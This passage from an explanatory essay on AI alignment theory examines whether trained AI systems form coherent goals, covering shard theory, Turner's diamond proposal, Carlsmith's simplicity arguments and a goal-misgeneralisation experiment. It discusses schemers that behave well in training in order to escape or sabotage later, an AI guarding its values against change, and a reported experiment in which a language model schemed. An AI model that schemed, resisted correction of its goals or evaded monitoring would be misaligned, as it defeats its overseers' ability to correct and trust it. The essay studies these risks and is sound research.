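- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't reverse a preference between them. The choices about $1 million and $5 million break this condition.
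- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Yudkowsky believes the real support for his view is a different result, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern them. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

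Thornley doubts completeness more than the other conditions. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

Gaps can lead to losses. A person with the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without having a preference against either swap. But their preferences didn't force them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. A person following this rule would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar they gave up. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow the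 rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

One critic answered that real agents don't know which trades are coming, so an agent could turn something down and then find that every remaining option is worse. But that could also happen to an agent with complete preferences, so the problem isn't specific to agents with gaps in their preferences. Thornley's rule does make an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that turned down the egg with a dollar will refuse the egg alone, though it might have accepted the egg alone if it had never been offered the dollar.

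John Wentworth originally argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid exploitation indefinitely. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), persuaded him that such an agent could do better by changing itself. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents would fill in these gaps.

In one example, John and David share a pizza and are offered random changes of topping. They accept a change only if both of them prefer it. Each topping has one number for how much John likes it and another for how much David likes it.

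| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes sometimes keep them from getting it. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same.

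For instance, suppose that over 100 evenings, John would turn 12 mushroom pizzas into anchovy by conceding, and David would turn 24 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. (This ignores pizzas that change twice.) If John always concedes and a coin toss decides whether David does, they get on average 12 fewer mushroom pizzas, 12 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. Each gains 12 points. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts remain attractive until the pair's joint preferences have no important gaps left, and the pair then behaves like a single utility maximiser.

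They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both, although they could bet with each other or buy insurance. In the simple model, John and David plan ahead when signing the contract but never when trading. The contract would also need to adapt as they learn more. A reader added that negotiating has costs, and that the two might dislike deciding by lottery.

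Another critic thought the argument depends on having two negotiators. A single agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows a rule like Thornley's can't predictably do better by its own standards, so it has no reason to sign a contract. The argument therefore applies to shards only if they are enough like the negotiators, John and David.

### Bargaining between shards

To bargain in any meaningful sense, shards need standards for comparing plans. Suppose a mind has $n$ shards, and shard $i$ gives plan $x$ the utility $u_i(x)$. Suppose also that the mind never picks a plan when another one is at least as good for every shard and better for at least one. Economists call such a choice Pareto-optimal. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, a standard result guarantees that there are weights $w_i \ge 0$, not all zero, for which the chosen plan maximises

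$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(x)$$

Convexity means that if two combinations of utilities are available, so is every mixture of them. A mind that can choose between plans at random meets this condition.

For example, suppose a mind with a dog-shard and a diamond-shard has three plans. One gives the dog-shard 10 and the diamond-shard 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a compromise gives them 4 each. None of the three is better than another for both shards, but no weighting of the shards ranks the compromise first. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. If the mind can toss a coin between the two one-sided plans, each shard gets 5 on average, which is better for both than the compromise.

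This result covers a single choice. If the weights change with the situation, each choice can be Pareto-optimal under the current weights while the series of choices leaves every shard worse off, as Alice's trades did. To avoid this, the mind has to use one fixed set of weights. The juice-shard described earlier would have to trade some of its influence when juice is nearby for more influence at other times, so its value would in effect stop being contextual.

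Simple shards don't meet these conditions. A subshard like "if juice is in front of me, grab it" doesn't rank plans, doesn't evaluate situations in which it is inactive, and can't trade influence now for influence later. An observer could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as Shah does for a twitching robot, but the subshard couldn't use that function to evaluate a trade. Pope and Turner expect most shards to be simple, so the theorem wouldn't apply to most of them.

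Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks shard theory has a big gap because it doesn't explain how reflexes become rational negotiators. In his view, the theory reproduces, on a smaller scale, the old mystery of how an AI turns from a collection of crude rules into a rational agent. He still considers it an improvement on treating AI systems as either pure rule-followers or pure maximisers.

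Turner replied with the example of the baby who learns to plan around juice, but he agreed that a substantial gap remains. He said he was working on pseudocode for how a mind made of shards might plan and reflect. Until someone fills the gap, the bargaining argument shows only what would happen to shards that can compare plans and keep agreements, not how many shards will ever be able to do so.

### Reflection and compression

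An agent's planner might reconcile its shards without the shards having to negotiate. One writer who built on shard theory noticed that people can change their behaviour faster than the slow strengthening and weakening of shards would suggest. For example, someone who has given to local charities since childhood may stop soon after reading about utilitarianism, and a prisoner of a totalitarian state can imitate whichever values the guards want to see. The writer concluded that people have a planning process that aims to satisfy their shards and has to interpret what each shard is for.

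The same shards can lead to very different principles, depending on how a person interprets them. Someone who is afraid of spiders may decide that they dislike spiders or that they have a phobia they would like to cure. Someone brought up on strict moral rules may come to value the rules themselves, or may see them as useful guides to making people happy and so become a utilitarian. A clever but mistaken argument can also affect which principles a person adopts.

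Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, describes a related process he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He has also sketched an argument that this process could go to an extreme. As AI systems become more intelligent, they represent what they know in more compressed forms. If their goals are compressed in the same way, the systems may drift towards the simplest possible goals. Ngo thinks these would resemble filling the universe with "squiggles", small patterns of no value to people.

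One reader objected that compression applies to beliefs, not goals. An agent that adopts a better theory of the world has to restate its goal in new terms, but that gives it no reason to want something simpler. Ngo replied that minds don't separate goals from beliefs so cleanly. In people, wanting something is often much like deeply believing that it would be good, and he notices that he tries to simplify his moral views much as he does his other views. Supporters of shard theory would have trouble rejecting this reply, because Pope and Turner defend the same kind of entanglement between goals and beliefs.

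Other readers doubted that goals become simpler as intelligence increases. A person may represent any particular thing more efficiently than a dog does, but also represents many things a dog can't, such as differential calculus. Human goals seem more complicated than a dog's, and a dog's more complicated than a single-celled organism's. One reader's own values had become more complicated with age. Another suggested that a richer set of concepts might make very simple new goals available, but would also add new goals at every other level of complexity.

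Describing values more briefly is also different from changing them. Suppose an agent has 20 rules that take 50 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total. It finds a 200-bit principle that reproduces 15 of them and keeps the other five as exceptions, which reduces the total to 450 bits without changing how it acts. Dropping the exceptions would save another 250 bits, but the agent would then act differently in five kinds of situation. Ngo's conclusion requires many changes like dropping the exceptions, and an agent that still cares about the exceptions has a reason to refuse. People do sometimes drop their exceptions for the sake of a neat principle, so an AI might too.

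### The diamond proposal

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is the most detailed account of how a mind made of shards might become coherent. It describes how developers could train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Turner chose diamonds because human values are much harder to specify, and in his story the training can count as a success even if the AI kills everyone. He invented many of the details and presents the story as a template for training, not a forecast.

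Developers train a network to predict images and text and to imitate people, on data that features diamonds unusually often. The network then controls a robot. The developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects, so that "diamond" becomes the concept that best distinguishes rewarded approaches from penalised ones. The tasks become harder, from walking up to a diamond to playing chess and solving mazes, but each one ends near a diamond. Some shards develop for particular tasks, while every reward strengthens the diamond-shard.

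The AI eventually understands its own training. When it considers a plan that would make it care less about diamonds, it predicts that the plan will lead to fewer diamonds and rejects it. It might also install alarms that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values change too much.

By this stage the AI also has shards for power, reward, games and human approval, and these still interfere with one another. For example, its inclination to look at diamonds might keep it beside one diamond and make it miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Collecting the 100 first and looking afterwards would be better by every standard involved. Turner expects the AI to rewrite itself to remove such conflicts until it has one stable utility function that is active in every context. He calls this a "values handshake".

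One reader noted that the story depends heavily on early training shaping what comes later. It requires the diamond-shard to keep growing because it grew first, at the expense of other influences that would have earned the same reward. The reader suspected that this effect is weaker in very large networks, where gradient descent may strengthen everything that contributed to a success, but was unsure, partly because larger networks also get more data. The two versions of Hubinger's argument differ on this same question of how path-dependent training is.

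Soares replied in October 2022 that the plan would probably fail. He argued that an AI trained only around diamonds would never learn to think well, and that tasks requiring thought would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI would probably also learn several values that only resemble caring about diamonds, such as liking glittering things or liking to be close to diamonds.

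Soares's main objection was about reflection. Many human values apply only in narrow circumstances. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this might conclude that they should care about distant strangers too, or that they needn't care so much about the people in front of them. Reflection doesn't always favour the stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. Soares thought Turner's story didn't explain why an AI would favour diamonds after reflecting on its values.

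Turner answered that the chess games and mazes do require thinking, and that it doesn't matter if the AI acquires other values as long as it also values diamonds. He agreed that near misses were one of his main worries but expected fairly simple changes to training to deal with them. He also agreed that reflection can be sensitive to how an agent resolves its conflicts, and called for a mathematical theory of coalitions between values. But he asked why the diamond-shard, if it is strong when the AI chooses its utility function, wouldn't count against any function that leads to something other than diamonds.

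Part of the disagreement is about the aim. Soares described the original problem at MIRI as building an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, as a test of whether anyone knows how to direct an AI at a chosen target. Turner never claimed to have solved that problem. He thinks it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that settles on maximising a single ordinary quantity like diamonds, and he would be satisfied with an AI that makes many diamonds and also has other values.

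### What a merged goal would keep

A reader asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become an expected-utility maximiser anyway. Turner agreed that a wide range of such minds would, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". He imagined someone who cares about dogs and diamonds. If daydreaming about dogs at work leaves them with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds, both values give them a reason to change. They would adopt a utility function to serve the values they already have, and would reject one if they could foresee that it led to a universe full of meaningless dog-like and diamond-like patterns. Turner also doubted that they would put much effort into becoming consistent in situations they never expect to face.

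This concession brings Turner closer to Yudkowsky on the form an advanced agent's values will take, but not on their content. If Turner is right, the final goal depends on what training reinforced, and an agent has no reason to settle on an unrelated goal merely because it has a short description.

How much of each shard's value survives depends on the terms of the merger. Suppose a kilogram of matter can make one unit of diamonds or one unit of whatever the dog-shard favours, and the merged utility function gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each shard's utility is proportional to the amount it gets, the function is highest when all the matter becomes diamonds and the dog-shard gets nothing. If each shard's utility grows with the logarithm of that amount, the function is highest when 60 per cent of the matter goes to diamonds and 40 per cent to the dog-shard. A dog-shard sophisticated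 enough to predict this would oppose the proportional version. Turner also expects the shards to gain from specialisation, with each resource going to the value that can use it best.

A simpler shard would lack this defense. In response to Turner and Soares, one commenter compared the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it with a considered belief that eating ice cream is valuable. The commenter expected an agent reflecting on its values to keep mainly those most closely connected to planning, such as gaining power or doing research, and to treat the rest as quirks to work around. In Turner's own story, the AI has a power-seeking shard because gaining power helps with so many tasks. If an aversion to deceiving people were only a reflex, an AI might remove it as a person gets rid of a phobia.

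The falling birth rates mentioned earlier are also some evidence about whether a strong value survives greater knowledge and power. A respondent to one of Turner's defenders argued that birth rates fell because desires that compete with having children have become much easier to satisfy. The defender replied that most people in rich countries still don't give up having children for education. Both observations fit a value that survives but has less influence relative to competing desires.

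The reader who had prompted Turner's concession was still worried. Shards needn't be very intelligent, so they might choose a bad utility function by mistake. Competition might also force AI systems to become maximisers before they know how to do so without losing what they value. A merger that preserved an AI's values perfectly would still be dangerous if those values, or the balance between them, differed from people's. Turner's argument gives an AI a reason to protect whatever values it has when it merges them, so developers would need to have instilled the right ones by then.

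## Whether entanglement weakens the simplicity argument

If shard theory is right, a goal has no description length of its own, because the parameters that encode it also encode skills. But the simplicity argument could be weak even if networks do store goals in a separate slot. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith assumes such a slot for the sake of argument and estimates how much space a simpler goal would save.

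### What counts as simple

Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity that he thinks Hubinger sometimes conflates. Re-writing simplicity depends on how long a program would have to be to reproduce a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity depends on how many of its parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers to reason about parameters because the length of a rewritten program depends on the language, whereas parameters are a limited resource that training must divide among jobs. A network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others, and so can get more reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to think that training favours simplicity at all.

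Entanglement makes parameter simplicity hard to apply to a goal. If the same 1,000 parameters recognise coins and steer the agent towards them, there is no way to count how many belong to the goal. One can still compare whole networks by how many parameters each needs to earn the same reward, and a defender of the simplicity argument would have to rely on that comparison.

Some people also call a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. In a town with one murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because saying that schemers are simple in this sense only repeats the claim that they are likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar objection to description length. Belrose and Pope argue that if the chosen language gives short codes to likely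 hypotheses, "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about simplicity can't show which hypothesis is more likely. The objection doesn't apply to a count of parameters, which doesn't depend on how likely training is to produce the network.

### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith starts by estimating how many parameters a model needs to store a concept such as honesty. A language model with a trillion parameters plausibly represents at least 10,000 concepts of similar complexity. If these take up at most 1 per cent of its parameters, each takes at most about a million. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

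This comparison still favours the schemer too much, because a schemer also has to know what honesty is in order to fake it. The relevant difference is how many extra parameters it takes to make an existing concept guide behaviour. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to learn, but he sees no obvious reason why someone who has both concepts should need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

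If a goal is a pointer that means "go for that", some pointers will be shorter than others only if the network stores its concepts in something like a numbered database. Carlsmith imagines the training goal at location 12,634, reward at location 35,364, and a goal that would motivate scheming somewhere in the first 100. In binary, these numbers take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits. The pointer to the scheming goal is therefore at least 7 bits shorter than the pointer to the training goal, so a simplicity prior favors the scheming goal by at least 128 to 1.

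To put an upper limit on the saving, he supposes that the database holds $2^{50}$ concepts, or about a thousand trillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient labeling system uses at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the training goal has a label of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. If every label had exactly 50 bits, no goal would be simpler than any other. The simplicity argument would then reduce to the counting argument, because schemers could have an advantage only through the number of goals that would motivate them.

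Carlsmith also finds the argument's prediction about a schemer's goal hard to believe. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" has the shortest pointer of any long-term goal. If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't matter, then an agent trained entirely on gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. One could reply that a concept becomes easier to point to if it matters during training, but the training goal and reward matter a great deal then, so their pointers should become shorter too.

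Very strong selection for simplicity would remove the schemer's reason to scheme. A schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goal. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones no matter how well the model behaves, good behaviour protects only the simplest goal. Hubinger suggested in reply that a model might behave well in case its goal is the one training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would reason this way if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

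### Whether 50 bits is a small difference

A 50-bit advantage in simplicity could be negligible or overwhelming, depending on how gradient descent selects a model. If simplicity matters because a model can use the spare parameters to get more reward, 50 parameters in a trillion make no noticeable difference. But if training follows a simplicity prior, 50 bits give odds of $2^{50}$ to 1 in favor of the simpler model, however large the rest of the network is. Carlsmith calls the schemer's advantage very small because he measures it as a share of the network. He doesn't assume that training follows a simplicity prior, though he reads Hubinger as assuming this.

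There is good evidence that small networks have a roughly exponential bias toward simple functions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) set a network's parameters at random and looked at which Boolean functions resulted. A Boolean function turns a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The probability of getting a function $f$ followed $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity based on file compression. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this kind of bias to redundancy, because far more parameter settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one.

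Gradient descent also tends to find simple functions early. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study in which networks learned functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one. It also cites work which found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have such an extreme bias towards simplicity that researchers can construct noisy data sets they fail to learn from. But other researchers have designed networks that favour complex functions, so the bias depends on the architecture.

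Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters a little at each step of training, has a related effect. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result about transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each parameter to a fixed precision $\delta$. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, and let $S(f)$ be the total size of the parameters in the smallest network that computes $f$, measured in units based on $\delta$. For complicated functions,

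$$S(f) \approx \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,200, and another 50 bits would raise it by a little over 2. The theorem doesn't establish whether a difference this small matters, because the two sides could differ by one part in a thousand, or about 50 units, while their ratio still approaches 1. Musat adds that the connection with Solomonoff's prior holds only for networks that minimise the training objective perfectly, and probably not for the wider distribution of networks that fit the data.

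The experiments on Boolean functions don't settle the question either, since they used small networks and a rough estimate of complexity. They also measured the complexity of entire functions, and a schemer's function includes the point at which it stops cooperating. Belrose and Pope think this counts against schemers, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle signs that it could escape. They add that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning.

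Neither point is very strong for current language models. Adding "not" to a request can reverse the correct answer, so these models already learn to respond sharply to small differences. A model that writes out its reasoning can also take many more steps than it has layers. Musat cites proofs that a transformer able to write intermediate text can, in principle, carry out any computation.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that these results apply to goals. A preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world if the world follows simple patterns, but there is no true goal for the network to discover. This objection is less convincing if goals and beliefs share parameters, as shard theory suggests, because a bias that simplifies beliefs might also simplify goals.

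### A policy made of habits

Suppose a policy consists of 1,000 stored habits tuned to the trained task, each taking 20 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits. The policy contains no separate statement of its goal, so a schemer can't be made shorter by replacing that statement with a simpler one.

A schemer could keep the habits and add its own goal and a way to decide when to abandon them, but that would make it longer than the original policy. It could instead drop the habits, saving 20,000 bits, and use its world model to work out what to do in each situation. It would then be much shorter but slower. An honest model could drop its habits too, and work out what its developers want each time.

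Let the schemer's extra machinery take 200 bits and a planner that can replace the habits take 1,000. As in the earlier example, a goal about gold coins takes 30 bits and a pointer to the developers' wishes takes 80. Following a habit takes one step of computation, planning takes 500, and a schemer needs ten more steps to work out that it should behave well. All the models have the same world model, so its length cancels. Suppose that training favours the model with the lowest value of

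$$C = \ell + cT$$

where $\ell$ is the model's length in bits, $T$ is the number of steps it takes per decision, and $c$ is the number of bits that one step is worth.

| Model | Bits | Steps | Cost at $c=1$ | Cost at $c=10$ | Cost at $c=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits only | 20,000 | 1 | 20,001 | 20,010 | 20,100 |
| Schemer that keeps the habits | 20,230 | 11 | 20,241 | 20,340 | 21,330 |
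| Honest planner | 1,080 | 500 | 1,580 | 6,080 | 51,080 |
| Scheming planner | 1,030 | 510 | 1,540 | 6,130 | 52,030 |

The scheming planner has the lowest total of length and running time if each step counts as less than 5 bits. From 5 to about 38 bits, the honest planner has the lowest total, and above that the original habits do. The schemer that keeps the habits never has the lowest total, because it is both longer and slower than the habits alone.

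Hubinger's assumption that the models differ only in their goals therefore fails under entanglement, but whether this helps or hurts the schemer depends on how limited computation is. When computation is plentiful, the shortest models have no stored habits, and their goals compare much as Hubinger described. When computation is scarce, storing answers is worthwhile, as Millidge argued, and a schemer has to store the habits as well as its own goal. If real networks contain many habits that a planner could have worked out for itself, that is evidence that training doesn't select only for short descriptions.

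Real networks may use habits in familiar situations and plan in unfamiliar ones. A schemer built this way would already have a planner, so the extra machinery for scheming might take far fewer than 200 bits. Whether it could scheme would then depend on how easily the planner could overrule the habits.

### How much scheming slows a model down

Carlsmith tries to compare the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it saves, for a network of realistic size. He supposes that the network can take fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that a schemer uses at least ten of them to decide to behave well, which is around 0.1 per cent of its computation. A schemer that needs a million fewer parameters out of a trillion saves only 0.0001 per cent of them, and one that needs only 50 fewer saves 20,000 times less than that. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning matters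 more.

These percentages measure different resources, though, and nobody knows how many parameters a step of computation is worth. Carlsmith notes that the calculation also changes if the model has a memory and doesn't need to decide again for every input. For example, if it decides only once while writing 1,000 tokens, and uses 10,000 steps for each token, those ten steps are 0.0001 per cent of its computation, the same as the percentage of parameters saved in his more generous estimate.

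Other parts of scheming are harder to do only once. A schemer has to keep checking whether it could escape, and Carlsmith expects this to take considerable effort if developers monitor it closely and set traps. Sabotaging the developers' work without getting caught would take even more effort. He compares a spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretends to be loyal with one who also damages the project.

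A model could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its parameters to avoid repeating the reasoning behind it. But the stored conclusion would take up space, as a goal does. Once the conclusion produced good behaviour by itself, gradient descent might remove the goal that had led to it, and the model would no longer be a schemer.

Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably counts against it more than the simplicity of a schemer's goal counts in its favor, but that both effects may be too small to matter. Stopping training a little earlier, or giving the model more room to write out its reasoning, could easily have a larger effect. If so, neither the simplicity argument nor the extra reasoning gives much reason to expect scheming or rule it out.

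### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls a system's goal-directedness clean if its goal is separable from the abilities it uses to pursue that goal, and messy if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that become active in particular situations. A mind made of shards would be messy. He considers the distinction a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also reach for a biscuit without deciding to when they pass the jar.

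The range of tasks affects how messy a successful system will be, because training on more varied tasks favours explicit reasoning. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, but the same instincts might fail in another market. Carlsmith expects AI systems to remain somewhat messy even when somewhat more capable than humans, because their computing power and the range of situations they train on will still be limited.

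Messiness could make a schemer worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Bob will probably do the job less efficiently, because he will be gentler with the animals and the work will upset him. If a schemer's values interfered with its work in this way, it would earn less reward than an honest model, so reward as well as inductive bias would affect which of the two training produces.

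Carlsmith gives this argument little weight. Many people work well purely for money, and some spies perform well in governments they despise. An AI system may also have no equivalent of Bob's distress.

Scheming may still require cleaner goals than the training tasks do. A model that answers short requests could earn much of its reward through good habits. A schemer's good habits would have to depend on its calculation that good behaviour will lead to power, and it would have to be ready to drop them if that calculation changed. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. It adapts its play well enough to win, but would need to be much more goal-directed to win as part of a plan to gain power after training.

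### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Belrose and Pope argue that the literature on scheming seems to have taken its ideas about inductive bias from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that gives shorter programs more weight. They trace the worry to speculation by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If someone searches for the shortest program that produces some data, without limiting how long it can run, the program they find might simulate a universe with very simple laws where intelligent beings eventually evolve. These beings might realise that someone is using their universe to make predictions, and give the right answers as part of a plan to escape. The program could be short because the laws are simple, but it might take an enormous amount of computation to run.

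Belrose and Pope object that neural networks are nothing like unbounded searches, and Carlsmith also doubts that such searches tell us much about them. But rejecting the comparison barely weakens Hubinger's argument. That argument requires training to favour goals with short descriptions, and Hubinger supported it with evidence from real networks.

Byrnes pointed out that Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, while a speed prior favours programs that need less computation. Deception takes more computation than honesty because the deceiver must track both the truth and a false story. Byrnes accepted this as evidence against scheming but thought it might be extremely weak. Davis replied that he had assumed networks behave more like a speed prior. In the example of the 1,000 habits, Byrnes and Davis disagree about the value of $c$.

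One of the essay's authors rejected both priors because gradient descent works on a network with a fixed running time as well as a fixed size. If this is right, it also weakens the objection that schemers are slow. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation for each token whether or not it schemes, so the extra reasoning puts it at a disadvantage only if it could have used those steps to do the task better.

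Sterkenburg is cautious for a more general reason. Any program that makes predictions counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits on its computation, so saying that neural networks approximate it doesn't rule anything out. On this view, the finding by Mingard and colleagues is interesting because it identifies a particular bias, towards functions that a popular type of compression makes short. Experiments on small Boolean functions can't show whether a schemer would be simple by that measure.

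Belrose and Pope suggest parts of the brain as a better comparison. The language areas of someone's cortex don't pretend to process language in order to pursue a hidden objective. But an AI system that carries out long projects is more like a whole person than a brain region, and people sometimes scheme.

### Arguments for scheming without a goal slot

Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, describes a route to scheming that doesn't depend on which goal is simplest. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.) On this route, a model develops an ambitious long-term goal during training because pursuing it happens to coincide with high reward. Once the model understands its situation, the goal gives it a reason to behave well and wait. Shards could have the same effect as a goal stored in one place if they favoured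 results far in the future and were active when the model planned.

It is hard to explain why training would produce such a goal. Curiosity and power are useful in many tasks, but this doesn't give a model a reason to seek them after a task ends. Developers could also penalise power-seeking before the model understands its situation well enough to hide it. Carlsmith still takes this route seriously, because developers may not anticipate every bad goal. A model trained on large amounts of text may also be close to understanding its situation before developers start to correct its goals.

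Entanglement matters more to another of his arguments, which resembles Hubinger's account of high path dependence. Once a model understands its situation, gradient descent will make whichever change to its goal improves reward most easily. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be the closest to the model's current goal. Similarly, if Bob lives within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest is probably Chinese. But this inference is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. Schemers' goals may be clustered too, because they all extend beyond the current task.

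In a clean system, gradient descent might only have to make the goal longer-term. In a messy one, it would also have to redirect habits and patterns of attention that formed around short tasks, and perhaps build new mechanisms for long-term planning. Correcting a slightly mistaken idea of honesty would probably be easier than making all these changes. Carlsmith thinks this difference gives non-schemers a significant advantage.

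A schemer's goal may also be less secure in a messy system. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another section of Carlsmith's report, considers the argument that once a schemer is pursuing high reward, training will improve its abilities without changing its goal. Carlsmith notes that this makes most sense if its goal and abilities are separable. If they share parameters, improving the abilities could change the goal as well.

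In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain scheming without assuming a slot. They describe an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions and may be active only in certain contexts. These are much like shards, and one of their examples is Turner's rubbish-collecting robot. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions it predicts will bring about a particular result, but they don't claim the network has a separate mechanism for motivations or beliefs.

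In the basic model, several kinds of motivation can lead to the highest reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely connected with keeping its influence after training. A schemer wants that influence as a means to something else. A "kludge" has many narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour, such as wanting to pass tests when it writes code and to please users in conversation.

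Simplicity could count against kludges of many narrow motivations, because one general motivation might produce good behaviour in every context with fewer parameters. Mallen and Shlegeris note that earlier discussions usually meant the simplicity of a goal in isolation, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it. Their version counts all those weights, so it can hold up better under entanglement than Hubinger's. But this version favours fitness-seekers as well as schemers, so it gives no special advantage to arbitrary long-term goals.

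They also expect kludges to do worse when training introduces an unfamiliar task. A kludge may have no motivation suited to the task, while a fitness-seeker or schemer that knows what will earn reward can behave well immediately. Training would then strengthen the more general motivation. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motivation for each may be enough. Narrow habits are also faster, although a schemer or fitness-seeker could use them too.

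Mallen and Shlegeris add that a schemer's goals can depend on context. In experiments, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to prevent long-term harm in others, but rarely schemed in general. They acknowledge that the model may have cared about both goals in all of these contexts. Even so, a model might scheme for a value that is active only in some contexts, without pursuing a single goal all the time.

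In the May 2026 follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says the model leaves out how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, and that this reflection could turn out to be their main cause.

The model would also be less useful if training is strongly path-dependent, as it is in Pope and Turner's account of shards. For example, an AI that loses reward for cheating early in training might never try a subtler way of cheating that would have earned more. A prediction based only on which behaviour earns the most reward would then be wrong.

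## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can test whether a trained network stores its goal in one place by changing part of the network and checking whether it then pursues a different goal with the same skill. Most of these experiments use small networks that play video games. Since 2025, researchers have also found compact controls over the behaviour of language models.

### An agent that ran past its coin

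The earliest of these experiments looked mainly at behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

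An agent that runs right will pick up some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference might only mean that it had learned to avoid lava and monsters. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

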